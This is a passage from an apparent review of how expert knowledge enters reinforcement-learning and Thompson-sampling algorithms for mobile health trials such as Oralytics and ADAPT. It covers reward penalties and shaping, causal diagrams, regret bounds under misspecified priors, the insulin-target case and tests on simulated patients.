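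Some clinical rules concern the patient's condition, such as keeping oxygen above a certain level, and a filter on actions cannot guarantee that these are met. *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst et al., 2024) therefore enforces a clinical guideline's rules about actions with a strict filter and writes its rules about the patient's condition into the reward.

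### Knowledge in the reward

Games come with a score, but medicine does not. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for applying reinforcement learning to clinical data recorded over time. The penalty for frequent prompts in Oralytics shows what such a design involves. The design document by Trella and colleagues subtracts the following amount from the brushing score whenever the algorithm sends a prompt:

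penalty = ξ₁ × [*B* > 111 and *A* > 0.5] + ξ₂ × [*A* > 0.8].

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. *B* is the person's average brushing score in seconds over the last 14 decision times, and *A* is the share of those times with a prompt. Both are weighted so that the latest decision counts about 2.6 times as much as the one a week earlier. The formula reflects the scientists' beliefs that people stop responding when they get too many prompts and that good brushers reach this point sooner. The threshold of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in ROBAS 2, and the scientists chose 0.5 and 0.8 themselves.

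The penalty stands in for a calculation that a bandit leaves out. An algorithm that looks ahead should send a prompt only if

advantage(*s*) > *V*(after no prompt) − *V*(after a prompt),

where *V* is the expected total of future rewards. The right-hand side is the future loss that a prompt causes, and a bandit sets it to zero. Oralytics replaced the zero with a rough figure, which is still zero when recent prompts have been few and is ξ₁, ξ₂ or their sum when they have been many. It is never negative, so the design gives a prompt no credit for any lasting benefit, such as a brushing habit that continues after the prompts stop.

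In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, the team tried values between 0 and 180 for the penalty weights ξ₁ and ξ₂ in three simulated versions of the trial. Setting both to zero gave the worst brushing in every version. But the simulator made participants less responsive under the same conditions and thresholds that trigger the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty helps if the scientists are right about when people tire of prompts, but it cannot show whether they are right. The best weights also depended on how much responsiveness participants lost, and the best ξ₁ was zero when tired participants kept 80% of their response. The 2022 plan set both weights to 100 as a compromise, and the team later planned to tune them again for the final design.

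In the real trial the penalty probably applied rarely. Trella and colleagues report that the third quartile of *A* was about 0.45, so neither part of the penalty could apply at roughly three quarters of decision times. The third quartile of *B* was about 100 seconds, also below its threshold. The penalty may have helped to limit prompts, but the cap of 0.8 and the smoothing function would have achieved much of that reduction without it.

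The penalty also had no influence on prompting during the opening weeks. The prior distribution alone set the probabilities then, and the team had fitted it to plain brushing scores. The penalty entered only later, through the rewards in the algorithm's weekly update. HeartSteps V2 avoided this delay because, from the first decision, it compared the advantage directly with its estimate of future harm. The Oralytics reward model also had only a single slope for recent prompts and no term that combined them with recent brushing, so it could represent a sudden jump at 0.8, or a lower threshold for good brushers, only as a gradual decline for everyone.

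### Shaping the reward without changing the goal

The Oralytics penalty deliberately changes what the algorithm aims for. Potential-based shaping is a way of adding expert knowledge to the reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which scores how promising each state is. When an action takes the person from state *s* to state *s*′, the algorithm receives

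*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

instead of *r*. A move to a more promising state brings an immediate bonus, and moving back takes it away, apart from the discounting. The algorithm thus gets early feedback on progress whose real reward may arrive much later.

When the extra terms are added up over a whole course of *T* decisions, with the usual discounting, everything in the middle cancels and the sum is

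γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The starting state *s*₀ is the same whatever the algorithm does. The first term shrinks to zero if the course never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy then receives the same extra amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

This result holds only if the potential depends on the state and not on the action, and the shaping term uses the same γ that the algorithm uses to discount future rewards. If the course of treatment ends, the potential must have a fixed value at the end, such as zero. The state must also contain everything about the past that matters for the future, which is hard to guarantee for a person. Small violations may do little harm in practice. For example, ADAPT ends after 36 weeks, but with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 the leftover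 term is only about 2% of the final potential.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, not that an algorithm will find that policy from a few months of data. A poor potential can steer the algorithm towards the wrong states for a long time, though enough data will eventually correct it. Mistakes in shaping are therefore easier to recover from than mistakes in most other kinds of built-in knowledge in this section, because they slow learning but don't rule out the best policy.

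Potential-based shaping does not change which action is best in a bandit, because with γ at zero the shaping term reduces to −Φ(*s*), which is the same whether or not the algorithm sends a prompt. Oralytics could not have used shaping to represent delayed harm without giving up its bandit design.

### The ADAPT causal diagram

In ADAPT, the activity trial for people in cardiac rehabilitation, the reward is a weekly survey score of how the person feels about being physically active. The scientists chose it because people who enjoy activity seem more likely to keep it up. The algorithm decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send an activity suggestion, so twelve decisions share one reward. It learns separately for each person, from at most about 36 rewards.

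The designers dealt with this by first drawing a causal diagram, a set of arrows that states which variables they believe affect which. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (the abbreviation stands for "directed acyclic graph", a diagram whose arrows never lead back to their starting point) describes two routes from a suggestion to the weekly score:

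- Benefit: a suggestion affects the person's steps over the next four hours and how they expect their next activity to feel. These affect the score at the end of the week.
- Burden: a suggestion affects how much the person uses the app, wears the activity wristband and completes the daily surveys. These affect how useful the person finds the system the following week, which then affects that week's steps and expectations, and through them the score a week later.

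In a causal diagram, leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one. A missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows for an effect whose estimated size may still be zero.

The missing arrows allow the algorithm to work with a short state. Apart from some recent context, such as activity over the past seven days, earlier weeks in the diagram influence later ones only through two weekly quantities: the feeling score and perceived utility, which is how useful the person finds the system. Once the algorithm has estimates of these two, it can discard the older surveys and sensor records. The state then consists of 15 numbers, including the two estimates, a measure of uncertainty about the feeling score, running summaries of the current week and the recent context. The model of long-term value has 27 coefficients, of which 11 describe how the effect of a suggestion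 varies. The designers chose those 11 to keep the model small and scientifically sensible, rather than deriving them from the diagram. Without the diagram, there would have been far more candidate variables, and one person provides at most 432 decisions. The short state also means that the algorithm cannot detect a slow change that shows up in neither weekly quantity, such as a habit that takes two months to form.

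The diagram also guides the estimation of quantities that the system cannot fully observe. Participants get a 12-question survey in some weeks and a three-question version in others, and they will skip some surveys altogether. The system therefore keeps many guesses of the feeling score and projects each one to the current week using the previous week's steps and expectations. It then gives more weight to the guesses that fit the new information, a method called particle filtering. A full survey determines the score, while a short survey or a step count only narrows the range. The average of the guesses is that week's reward, and their spread is included in the state as a measure of uncertainty.

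The designers judged the evidence on perceived utility too weak to support a filter of this kind for each person. They used a fixed formula instead, with weights estimated from an earlier ADAPT trial:

utility = 0.915 + 0.119 × last week's utility + 0.318 × page views + 0.232 × wristband wear + 0.905 × daily surveys completed,

where the last three quantities are normalised weekly averages. The regression also included the answers to two weekly questions about whether the app was useful and helpful, but under the rule that no weight could be negative, their weight came out at zero. The variable called perceived utility therefore measures how diligently people use the system and contains nothing that they report about its usefulness. Someone who stops filling in surveys because of illness or a holiday will look like someone who is tired of the suggestions. The weights came from 28 people followed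 for about 12 weeks and will stay fixed throughout the new trial, which makes this probably the weakest fixed element in the design.

The designers also assume that a skipped weekly survey gives information about burden but no further information about how the person feels about activity. A patient who skips the survey because exercise has become unpleasant would violate this assumption. The team describes it as a working assumption that does not follow from the diagram.

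The design represents benefit and burden as separate routes, so the algorithm can learn that a suggestion can raise today's steps and still do harm overall. In Oralytics, experts fixed the size of the burden and the thresholds at which it began, whereas in ADAPT they fixed only the route, and the participant's data help determine how strong the effect is. To learn this, the algorithm must look several weeks ahead, because burden reaches the feeling score a week later than benefit does and can keep accumulating. With a weekly discount factor of 0.5, a score five weeks after the first one a suggestion can influence would count 3% as much as the first. With 0.9, which the team chose after simulated trials, it counts 59% as much.

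The diagram's last use is to divide the weekly reward among the 12 decisions. Ordinarily, the algorithm would have to pass credit for a good week backwards from Saturday's decision to Monday's through a chain of uncertain estimates. The diagram identifies measurements that lie between each decision and the weekly score, and the design uses these to share out the reward directly. The system starts with the measurements it takes once a day, which both of that day's suggestions can affect, and uses a regression to split each of them between morning and afternoon. For step counts, a similar regression isolates the part that the suggestion caused. A further regression then looks for weights η such that

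η·*x*₁ + η·*x*₂ + … + η·*x*₁₂ ≈ the week's reward,

where each *x* lists about 20 features of one decision, including the results of the earlier regressions. Each decision receives its own η·*x* as its reward, so a suggestion that appears to have led to more walking can earn a larger share.

Nobody ever observes the individual shares, only their total. One participant supplies at most about 36 totals for estimating some 20 weights, so estimates from the earlier trial, which serve as the prior, do much of the work. The final design combines this sharing with potential-based shaping, using estimated utility as the potential:

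weekly reward = next week's feeling score + 0.9 × next week's utility − this week's utility.

The shaping term brings signs of burden forward by a week. In the team's simulations, only the combination did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had strong effects.

### When the fixed part is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the algorithm cannot correct errors in the expert knowledge built into it. The ADAPT team acknowledges this limitation, since its system relies on a roughly correct causal diagram, and recommends testing how the results change under other diagrams. Some medical rules that seemed well supported later turned out to be harmful, and one of the best known concerns blood sugar in intensive care.

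*Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (van den Berghe et al., 2001) reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium. Doctors gave half the patients enough insulin to keep their blood glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and let it rise to about 180 to 200 in the others. Deaths in intensive care fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Professional bodies soon recommended tight control, and many hospitals adopted it. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial compared a target of 81 to 108 with a target of 180 or below in 6,104 patients in several countries. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, against 24.9% of the others. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others.

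If a hospital had built an insulin-dosing algorithm in 2005 with a fixed rule to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, the algorithm would have become better at keeping patients in that range, but none of its data would have shown how patients did at 150. Rewarding the algorithm for every hour in the range would have been just as bad, because its scores would have risen steadily while its patients died at a slightly higher rate. Reward shaping would have been safer if the real reward was survival and the glucose range supplied only the potential, because deaths would still have counted against the policy.

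A prior distribution would not have fully solved the problem. The difference in NICE-SUGAR was 2.6 percentage points, and detecting it took about 6,000 patients. A single unit that randomised 1,500 patients between the two targets would have estimated the difference with a standard error of about 2.3 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. An algorithm in one hospital whose prior favoured tight control, even weakly, could easily have continued to favour it for years. The objection to fixed rules is strongest where there are enough data to reveal the error, and in patient care there often are not.

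The case also shows that some rules have more support than others. Doctors knew that very low blood sugar can injure the brain, and a hard lower limit on glucose would have protected patients under either policy. The upper limit of 110 was an inference from one trial in one unit. Patients there also received a lot of intravenous glucose in the first days, which may explain part of the different result. It seems reasonable to fix the lower limit and leave the upper one open to revision.

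One reply to the objection is that people can change a rule even if the algorithm cannot. The Oralytics team widened its probability limits before the first trial and planned to redesign the algorithm for a second phase using what it had learned. Zhao recommends continued monitoring after an algorithm enters routine care, and says any material change in patients or practice should lead to a review, a return to the earlier system or a new prospective evaluation. Researchers can also check parts of a causal diagram against data between trials. If earlier weeks matter only through the quantities in the ADAPT state, older records should not improve predictions once those quantities are known, so an improvement would mean that the diagram is missing an arrow.

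Evidence about a banned action has to come from outside the trial that bans it. NICE-SUGAR could correct the glucose recommendation only because it randomised thousands of patients to a target outside the recommended range.

Another reply is to weaken the rule automatically when the evidence against it becomes strong. Tao, Qin and colleagues describe a treatment-planning system called Delphi whose rule constraints are adaptive. A simple way to get this behaviour is to treat the rule as highly probable rather than certain. Suppose the designers of a brushing app are 99% sure that a certain kind of message has no effect, and otherwise expect an effect of around 10 seconds in either direction. If one participant's full record gave an estimated effect of 5 seconds with a standard error of 10.5 seconds, they would still be about 99% sure of the rule. If data from 72 participants gave the same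 estimate with a standard error of 1.2 seconds, their confidence in the rule would fall to about 14%.

Only pooled data can therefore override the rule, because one person's data are too noisy. This works only if the algorithm sends the doubtful message often enough to collect the pooled data, and it cannot safely test a potentially lethal dose this way.

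## Mathematical results on good and bad priors

Mathematicians measure the cost of learning by regret. Over *T* decisions it is

regret(*T*) = [μ_best − μ(*a*₁)] + [μ_best − μ(*a*₂)] + … + [μ_best − μ(*a*_T)],

where μ(*a*) is the average reward of action *a* and μ_best is that of the best action. If a prompt shortens brushing by 10 seconds and an algorithm sends one at 80% of decision times, its expected regret grows by 8 seconds per decision. The growth should slow down as the algorithm learns that prompts do harm. If it continues at a steady rate however long the trial lasts, the regret is linear. An algorithm with a minimum prompt probability of 0.2, like the one in Oralytics, has some linear regret by design, here 2 seconds per decision.

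Theorems usually concern one of two kinds of average regret. Frequentist regret is an average over chance, with the true effects fixed. Bayesian regret is an average over both chance and the possible true effects, weighted by their probability under the prior. A bound on Bayesian regret is therefore guaranteed to hold for real patients only if the prior is right.

### Guarantees for a correct prior

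The best-known result comes from Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. For *K* actions and rewards that vary within a range of 1, they proved that

Bayesian regret ≤ √(*K* × *H* × *T* / 2).

*H* is the entropy of the best action, which measures how much uncertainty the prior leaves about which action is best. It is the sum of each action's probability of being best multiplied by the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. With two actions, *H* is 0.69 if the odds are even, 0.06 if one action is 99% likely to be best, and zero if one action is certain to be best. Under the Oralytics prior, a prompt had an 82% chance of helping someone who had opened the app the day before, so *H* was 0.47. The bound is 18% lower at 82% than at even odds, and 72% lower at 99%.

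The proof compares the algorithm's loss at each decision with what it learns. Russo and Van Roy divide the square of the expected loss by the expected fall in entropy, and show that this ratio never exceeds *K*/2 for Thompson sampling. The algorithm can therefore lose a lot only at decisions where it learns a lot about which action is best. It can learn at most *H* in total, which limits the total loss.

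If each action has *d* known features and the average reward is a weighted sum of them, the bound becomes √(*H* × *d* × *T* / 2). Russo and Van Roy call the choice of model family "hard knowledge" and the probabilities within it "soft knowledge". Hard knowledge lowers *d* and soft knowledge lowers *H*, so both reduce the bound, provided both are correct.

The analysis leaves out contextual bandits, so it is only a rough guide to Oralytics, and its bound is loose. If brushing scores range over 180 seconds and the odds are even, the bound on the loss over one person's 140 decisions is about 12.7 seconds per decision. If a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing, an algorithm choosing whether to send it can lose at most 5 seconds per decision, so the bound is uninformative for one person. For the pooled records of 72 people, the bound falls to 1.5 seconds per decision.

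Other guarantees also require a correct prior. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that Bayesian regret is at most 14√(*KT*) for any correct prior, and that it stays bounded over time if the designer knows the best action's average reward and a minimum gap between that action and the others. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes, on average, as any other policy, where a mistake is any choice of a worse action, however small the loss. The theorem requires the actions to be independent under the prior, so that rewards from one give no information about another, and it lets an action's rewards change only when the algorithm uses that action.

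If a designer is certain that prompts help, the prior has zero entropy over the best action, so Bayesian regret is zero whatever effect prompts actually have. Liu and Li (2015) therefore studied frequentist regret in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*.

### Too little probability on the truth

Liu and Li studied the simplest case, with two actions and two candidate models of the rewards, one of them true. If the prior assigns probability *p* to the true model, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(*T*/*p*) when *p* is small and to √((1 − *p*)*T*) when *p* is close to 1. Both rates are exact up to constant factors, as long as no single reward can shift the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor. Lowering *p* from 0.5 to 0.01, which makes the prior confident in the wrong model, multiplies the first expression by about seven, and raising it to 0.99 divides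 the second by about seven.

The proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true model's posterior probability has the same expected value after every decision. With a prior probability of 0.01, the reciprocal starts at 100 and still averages 100 across runs after a thousand decisions. In most runs it falls towards 1 as the algorithm identifies the true model, so in a few runs it must rise far above 100. The chance that the true model's probability ever drops to 0.001 can be as high as 10%, compared with at most 0.2% if the prior probability is 0.5.

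A run that goes wrong in this way can stay wrong for a long time. In the hardest cases that Liu and Li constructed for a poor prior, one action gives the same rewards under both models, so choosing it gives no evidence about which model is true. An algorithm that wrongly favours that action seldom tries the informative one. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds that the usual frequentist guarantees for Thompson sampling assume vague priors, which make the algorithm explore every action enough. If the prior makes the best action look unlikely to be best, the average loss per decision may never shrink to zero. A minimum probability for each action, such as the 0.2 in Oralytics, prevents the algorithm from neglecting an action because of a poor prior.

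Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measured how far a prior is from the correct one. Their measure ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to the same event. If *B* is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions, using the wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

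2 × *T*² × ε × *B*.

At each decision, the action probabilities of the two versions of the algorithm differ by at most 2ε on average. Over *T* decisions, the chance that their choices ever diverge is at most 2*T*ε, and a divergence can reduce the reward by at most *B* per decision. The team also proved a version for normal priors, for which the gap has no upper limit.

The loss grows smoothly with ε, but the bound has little practical use in a trial. No policy can lose more than *T* × *B* in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*T*), or 0.0036 for 140 decisions. Two normal priors with a standard deviation of 56 seconds are that close only if their means differ by less than about half a second. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the *T*² factor is unavoidable in the worst case, but their worst case has far more actions than decisions. With only two actions, the true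 loss is probably much smaller.

They also explain why an older argument for tolerating poor priors fails for short trials. Over a very long horizon, a prior only needs to give the truth a tiny probability, a "grain of truth", because data will eventually overwhelm the rest. A person who leaves after a few dozen decisions doesn't supply enough data for that. One remedy is to learn the prior from earlier people. In one of their simulations, with six correlated actions and ten decisions per episode, an algorithm that did this performed almost as well as one with the correct prior. However, it had first explored for 5,000 episodes, and few health trials have that many earlier patients.

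### A wrong centre and too narrow a width

A prior distribution can have its centre in the wrong place, or it can be too narrow. The Oralytics noise level shows how the two combine. Suppose the effect of a prompt is a single coefficient with a prior mean of 53 seconds, as Oralytics assumed for people who had opened the app, but the true effect is −10. Under the Bayesian update described earlier, the expected estimate reaches zero after

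*n* = (*m* / *τ*²) × σ² / (π(1 − π) × |*d*|)

decisions, where *m* is the prior mean, *τ* its standard deviation, σ² the noise variance of 3,878, π the probability of a prompt and *d* the true effect. Doubling the error in *m* only doubles *n*, but halving *τ* quadruples it.

| Prior standard deviation | Prompt probability | Decisions until the expected estimate reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 56 seconds | 0.5 | 26 |
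| 10 seconds | 0.5 | 822 |
| 10 seconds | 0.8 | 1,285 |

A prior centred on the wrong value does little lasting harm with the standard deviation of 56 that Oralytics used. Several hundred decisions would have accumulated before the first weekly update, though fewer from people who had just opened the app. With a standard deviation of 10, correcting the same error takes the data from nearly six people's whole trials.

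A confident prior also slows its own correction. With a prior mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 10, plain Thompson sampling would prompt with probability π = 0.8, the highest the limits allow. Each decision is then less informative, because π(1 − π) is 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the correction takes about 1,285 decisions instead of 822. The algorithm would stay at the 0.8 limit for roughly the first 850 of them, after which the probability would begin to fall and learning would speed up slightly. The limits therefore also protect participants from an overconfident prior, since without them, at a probability of 0.99, the correction would take about 20,800 decisions, twice as many as the whole trial contained.

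At a probability of 0.8, participants would together lose about 10,300 seconds of brushing, or nearly three hours, before the estimate reached zero. That total doesn't depend on how harmful the prompt is. If each prompt reduced brushing by 2 seconds instead of 10, it would do a fifth of the harm, but the error would take five times as long to correct.

A distribution can also become too narrow after the trial starts. Honda and Takemura (2013) studied normally distributed rewards with unknown mean and variance in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*. With a uniform prior, Thompson sampling achieves the best possible long-run regret, which grows with the logarithm of *T*. It does not achieve this with the Jeffreys prior or the reference prior, which statisticians designed to be neutral. With the Jeffreys prior, expected regret grows much faster, as a power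 of *T*.

The neutral priors give too little weight to large variances. If the best action produces a few low and similar rewards at the start, the algorithm treats it as reliably poor and hardly ever tries it again. Honda and Takemura point out that this seldom happens but causes a very large loss when it does, so the average over many runs can look bad even though most runs go well. For an algorithm that learns separately for each patient, a rare bad run means a few patients get poor treatment for the whole trial. Oralytics avoided this risk by using pilot data to fix the noise variance in advance.

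*An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) reports a similar failure in simulated treatment. Thompson sampling explored poorly for one simulated patient because its posterior distribution narrowed too early. The researchers suspect that their method ignored uncertainty about some of the patient's characteristics. They had not used informative priors and expect representative ones, for instance from randomised trials, to help.

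### A missing variable or effect

More data eventually correct a prior with the wrong centre, even a narrow one, but not a model that lacks a variable on which the effect depends. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds for people who live alone and subtracts 10 seconds for people who live with others, and the trial has equal numbers of both. A pooled model with one coefficient for everyone will converge to an estimate of zero, and more participants will only narrow the uncertainty around it. Prompting only those who live alone would gain 5 seconds per decision on average, and the algorithm will miss that gain for as long as it runs. A separate algorithm for each person would avoid the error, but one person's data are too noisy to show a 10-second effect reliably.

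*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example by Bareinboim and co-workers in which the missing variable is the person's own inclination. A casino has two machines, and hidden factors influence both which machine a player feels drawn to and whether it pays out. Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine, while players assigned a machine at random win 30%. If both inclinations are equally common, players who go against theirs must win 45% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling compares only the machines' average win rates, which are equal, so its regret grows linearly. A version that records the player's inclination before choosing can learn to go against it. In medicine, the treatment a clinician was about to choose may carry similar information that the record lacks.

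Thompson sampling can also settle on the worse action when none of its candidate models is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens with two actions and two models. Suppose people really brush for 60 seconds after a prompt and 70 seconds without one. Model A predicts 62 and 50 seconds, so it favours prompting, and model B predicts 40 and 68, so it favours not prompting. Prompted sessions fit A better and unprompted sessions fit B better. If the early sessions happen to favour A, the algorithm prompts more, collects more sessions that fit A and settles on prompting, the worse action. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-confirming. Keeping the probability of prompting between 0.2 and 0.8 would not correct the error here, because four sessions in five would still support A.

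In the opposite regime, each model poorly fits the data that its favoured action produces. The probabilities then swing between the models indefinitely, and the algorithm keeps using the worse action some of the time. Regret is linear in both regimes, except when the algorithm happens to settle on the better action in the self-confirming one. If one model fits better whichever action the algorithm takes, the algorithm converges on that model, whose favoured action may still be the worse one.

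Chance events early in a trial can also determine what researchers conclude from it. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows in simple settings that the estimated treatment effect can be positive in some repetitions of the same trial and negative in others, even with unlimited participants. This happens because the algorithm learns different policies in different repetitions.

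Causal diagrams can supply missing structure, but there is little theory about the effects of wrong diagrams. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2025) takes the arrows from experts or data and treats the exact strength of each relationship as uncertain. Its method learns an optimal policy if the model is sufficiently well specified. According to *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a review of methods that use such diagrams to choose experiments, researchers have largely not explored how missing, spurious or reversed arrows affect performance. The ADAPT team therefore has no theorem for estimating how much a wrong arrow in its own diagram could hurt performance.

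### Discounting or testing a doubtful prior

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, proved that no algorithm can tell from the data alone when to use earlier data and when to ignore them. Suppose an earlier trial found message 1 better than message 2. New patients might respond the same way, or they might respond better to message 2, and the earlier data would be identical in both cases. To benefit from those data in the first case, the algorithm must try message 2 less often than a cautious algorithm would. In the second case, it would then discover too late that message 2 is better. The result holds even if the earlier trial was infinitely large.

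The designer can avoid this problem by stating in advance how far the old and new averages can differ. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm calculates two optimistic estimates of each action's value, one from the new data alone and one from the old and new data combined, plus an allowance for the stated difference. It uses the lower of the two, so the earlier data affect the result only when they lower the estimate. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, reached the same impossibility result for trials that aim to identify the best treatment, and proposed a similar remedy. Both remedies rely on a fixed bound that the data cannot revise, unlike a prior belief, so the guarantee fails if the bound is too small.

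A single bound can waste useful data, because an earlier walking trial may predict the effect of time of day well but the effect of a new smartwatch poorly. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the designer set a separate bound for each feature or combination of features, and keep an estimate from the new data alone as a fallback. They also propose a way to estimate the bounds during the trial, but note that the trial's rewards cannot determine them without further assumptions.

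*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) identifies underrating the best action as the critical error in earlier data. The simulations used four actions with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, 500 earlier observations of each, and a stated tolerance of 0.05. When the earlier data put the best action at 0.49, the algorithm still did better than one without earlier data. When they put it at 0.40, the algorithm chose the second-best action almost every time and its regret grew linearly. Overrating an action did no comparable damage, because an algorithm tries an overrated action and learns that its reward is lower. This suggests leaning towards optimism when unsure about harmless prompts, but that is poor advice for a drug dose that can injure.

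Another approach is to test the prior against the incoming data. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 10, 45 decisions at a probability of 0.5 would typically give an estimate of about −10 seconds, with a standard error of about 19. If the prior were right, the estimate should fall within about 21 seconds of the prior mean of 53 two times out of three, but −10 is 63 seconds away, three times as far. A simple check would therefore raise an alarm after about 45 decisions, whereas the Bayesian estimate takes 822 to reach zero, because the update averages a normal prior with the data however badly they disagree.

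*Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) automates a check of this kind. The algorithm starts with several candidate priors and drops any whose predictions exceed the observed rewards by too much in total. The proof that the correct prior survives with high probability assumes that it was among the candidates. The check detects only priors that overestimate rewards, so one that underestimates a treatment could pass. According to *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, how strongly to weight earlier information that may be wrong remains an open problem.

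### Assumptions that patients violate

Most of these theorems assume that an action's average reward stays the same, but it can change as people get used to prompts, fall ill or change their routines. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) extends the approach of Russo and Van Roy to a best action that changes over time, replacing the entropy *H* with the rate at which new uncertainty about the best action arises. If the best action has a 1% chance of switching at each decision, or about once every seven weeks in Oralytics, the bound for 140 decisions is about three and a half times its value for a stable best action. A prior that correctly identifies the best action on the first day then helps less, because that action may not remain the best.

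The theorems also assume a correct reward model, except for those about wrong models. Zhang and colleagues consider a correct model unlikely in digital health, partly because designers deliberately choose simple models to reduce noise. Bandit theorems leave out the delayed effects of a prompt.

Many of the guarantees describe what happens as *T* grows without limit, but trials are short. In the result of Prevost and colleagues, the main term grows with ln *T* and a lower-order term grows with (ln *T*)^0.8 × (ln ln *T*)^0.2. Before multiplying by constants, these are 4.9 and 3.9 at 140 decisions, and 9.2 and 6.9 for the pooled records of 72 people, so the lower-order term is too large to ignore in either case. The constants can also be huge. If the designer's tolerance covers the true difference by a margin of only 0.01, the lower-order term contains a factor of about 125 billion.

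## Tests on simulated patients

Theorems are of little use in designing a trial with 140 decisions per person, so designers usually test their algorithms on simulated patients first. They can simulate the same trial hundreds of times, changing one feature of the algorithm each time, and compare how the same patients do under each version. But the designers also decide how the simulated patients respond, often using the same beliefs they built into the algorithm.

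### How designers build a simulator

Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe five steps for building a simulator. The team draws a causal diagram of the coming trial, gathers earlier data that resemble it, fills the gaps between those data and the trial, fits models that generate people's behaviour, and makes variants of those models in case some assumptions are wrong. Gaps are common because a new trial often includes a message or a sensor that the earlier one lacked. If the trial adds a new kind of prompt, scientists state how strong an effect they expect compared with ordinary variation, and the simulator uses their figure. Expert opinion can therefore enter both the simulator and the algorithm.

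The simulated trial then repeats a loop in which the models generate a person's state, the algorithm chooses an action, the models generate an outcome with random noise, and the algorithm learns from it. To measure the effect of an informative prior distribution, a designer would run the algorithm on the same simulated people with that prior and again with a vague one. The ADAPT and Oralytics teams varied other parts of their algorithms instead.

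Sometimes the earlier data contain no interventions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, had records of about 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app. The records showed how running depends on the hour, the weekday and the weather, but not how people respond to notifications, so the team based that part of their simulator on psychological theory. In the simulator, a notification brings running fully to mind, the memory then fades by a fifth at each time step, and the urge to run drops after a run and slowly recovers.

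The algorithm decided every hour from 8:00 to 20:00 whether to send a notification, with at most 14 a week, and earned a reward if the simulated user ran within the hour. It learned to outperform three schedules that sent the same number of notifications without regard to context. The team also trained a version for 15,000 simulated weeks without the weekly limit. Its performance dropped sharply when they then imposed the limit, whereas versions trained under the limit did well. An algorithm therefore needs to be trained under such a limit. The experiment could not show whether 14 is a sensible limit, because the simulated users never became annoyed by notifications.

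### The ADAPT tests

The ADAPT team fitted its simulator to data from an earlier 12-week trial that sent activity suggestions at random. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* reports that 43 people had completed the trial. The team excluded eight for too little wristband or survey data and seven because their feeling scores were already close to the maximum, which left 28.

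For each of the 28 participants, the team fitted equations that follow the benefit and burden routes of the causal diagram. The equations for steps, expectations and feelings also use the other participants' data, but those for perceived utility use only the person's own. The simulator adds noise by resampling the equations' prediction errors for each person, preserving the errors' tendency to carry over from one measurement to the next.

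To check the fit, the team simulated each person's original trial 100 times, using the suggestions that person had received. The middle 95% of simulated values contained 92.7% of the observed feeling scores, 89.9% of the step counts and 93.8% of the expectation ratings. The simulated people therefore have realistic levels and fluctuations, at least in the data used for fitting. The check is much less informative about the effect of a suggestion, because suggestions account for a small part of the variation. The simulated trials also last three times as long as the original one, so the later weeks are an extrapolation.

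Some of the exclusions may make the simulated people too cooperative. Gazi and co-workers advise against removing disengaged participants from a simulator, because future trials will include such people and they may benefit most from a well-designed algorithm. The ADAPT team excluded eight people for missing data, including some with no weekly or no daily surveys on record. Anyone who left before the end of the 12 weeks was already missing from the 43. The burden of suggestions probably mattered most to these two groups.

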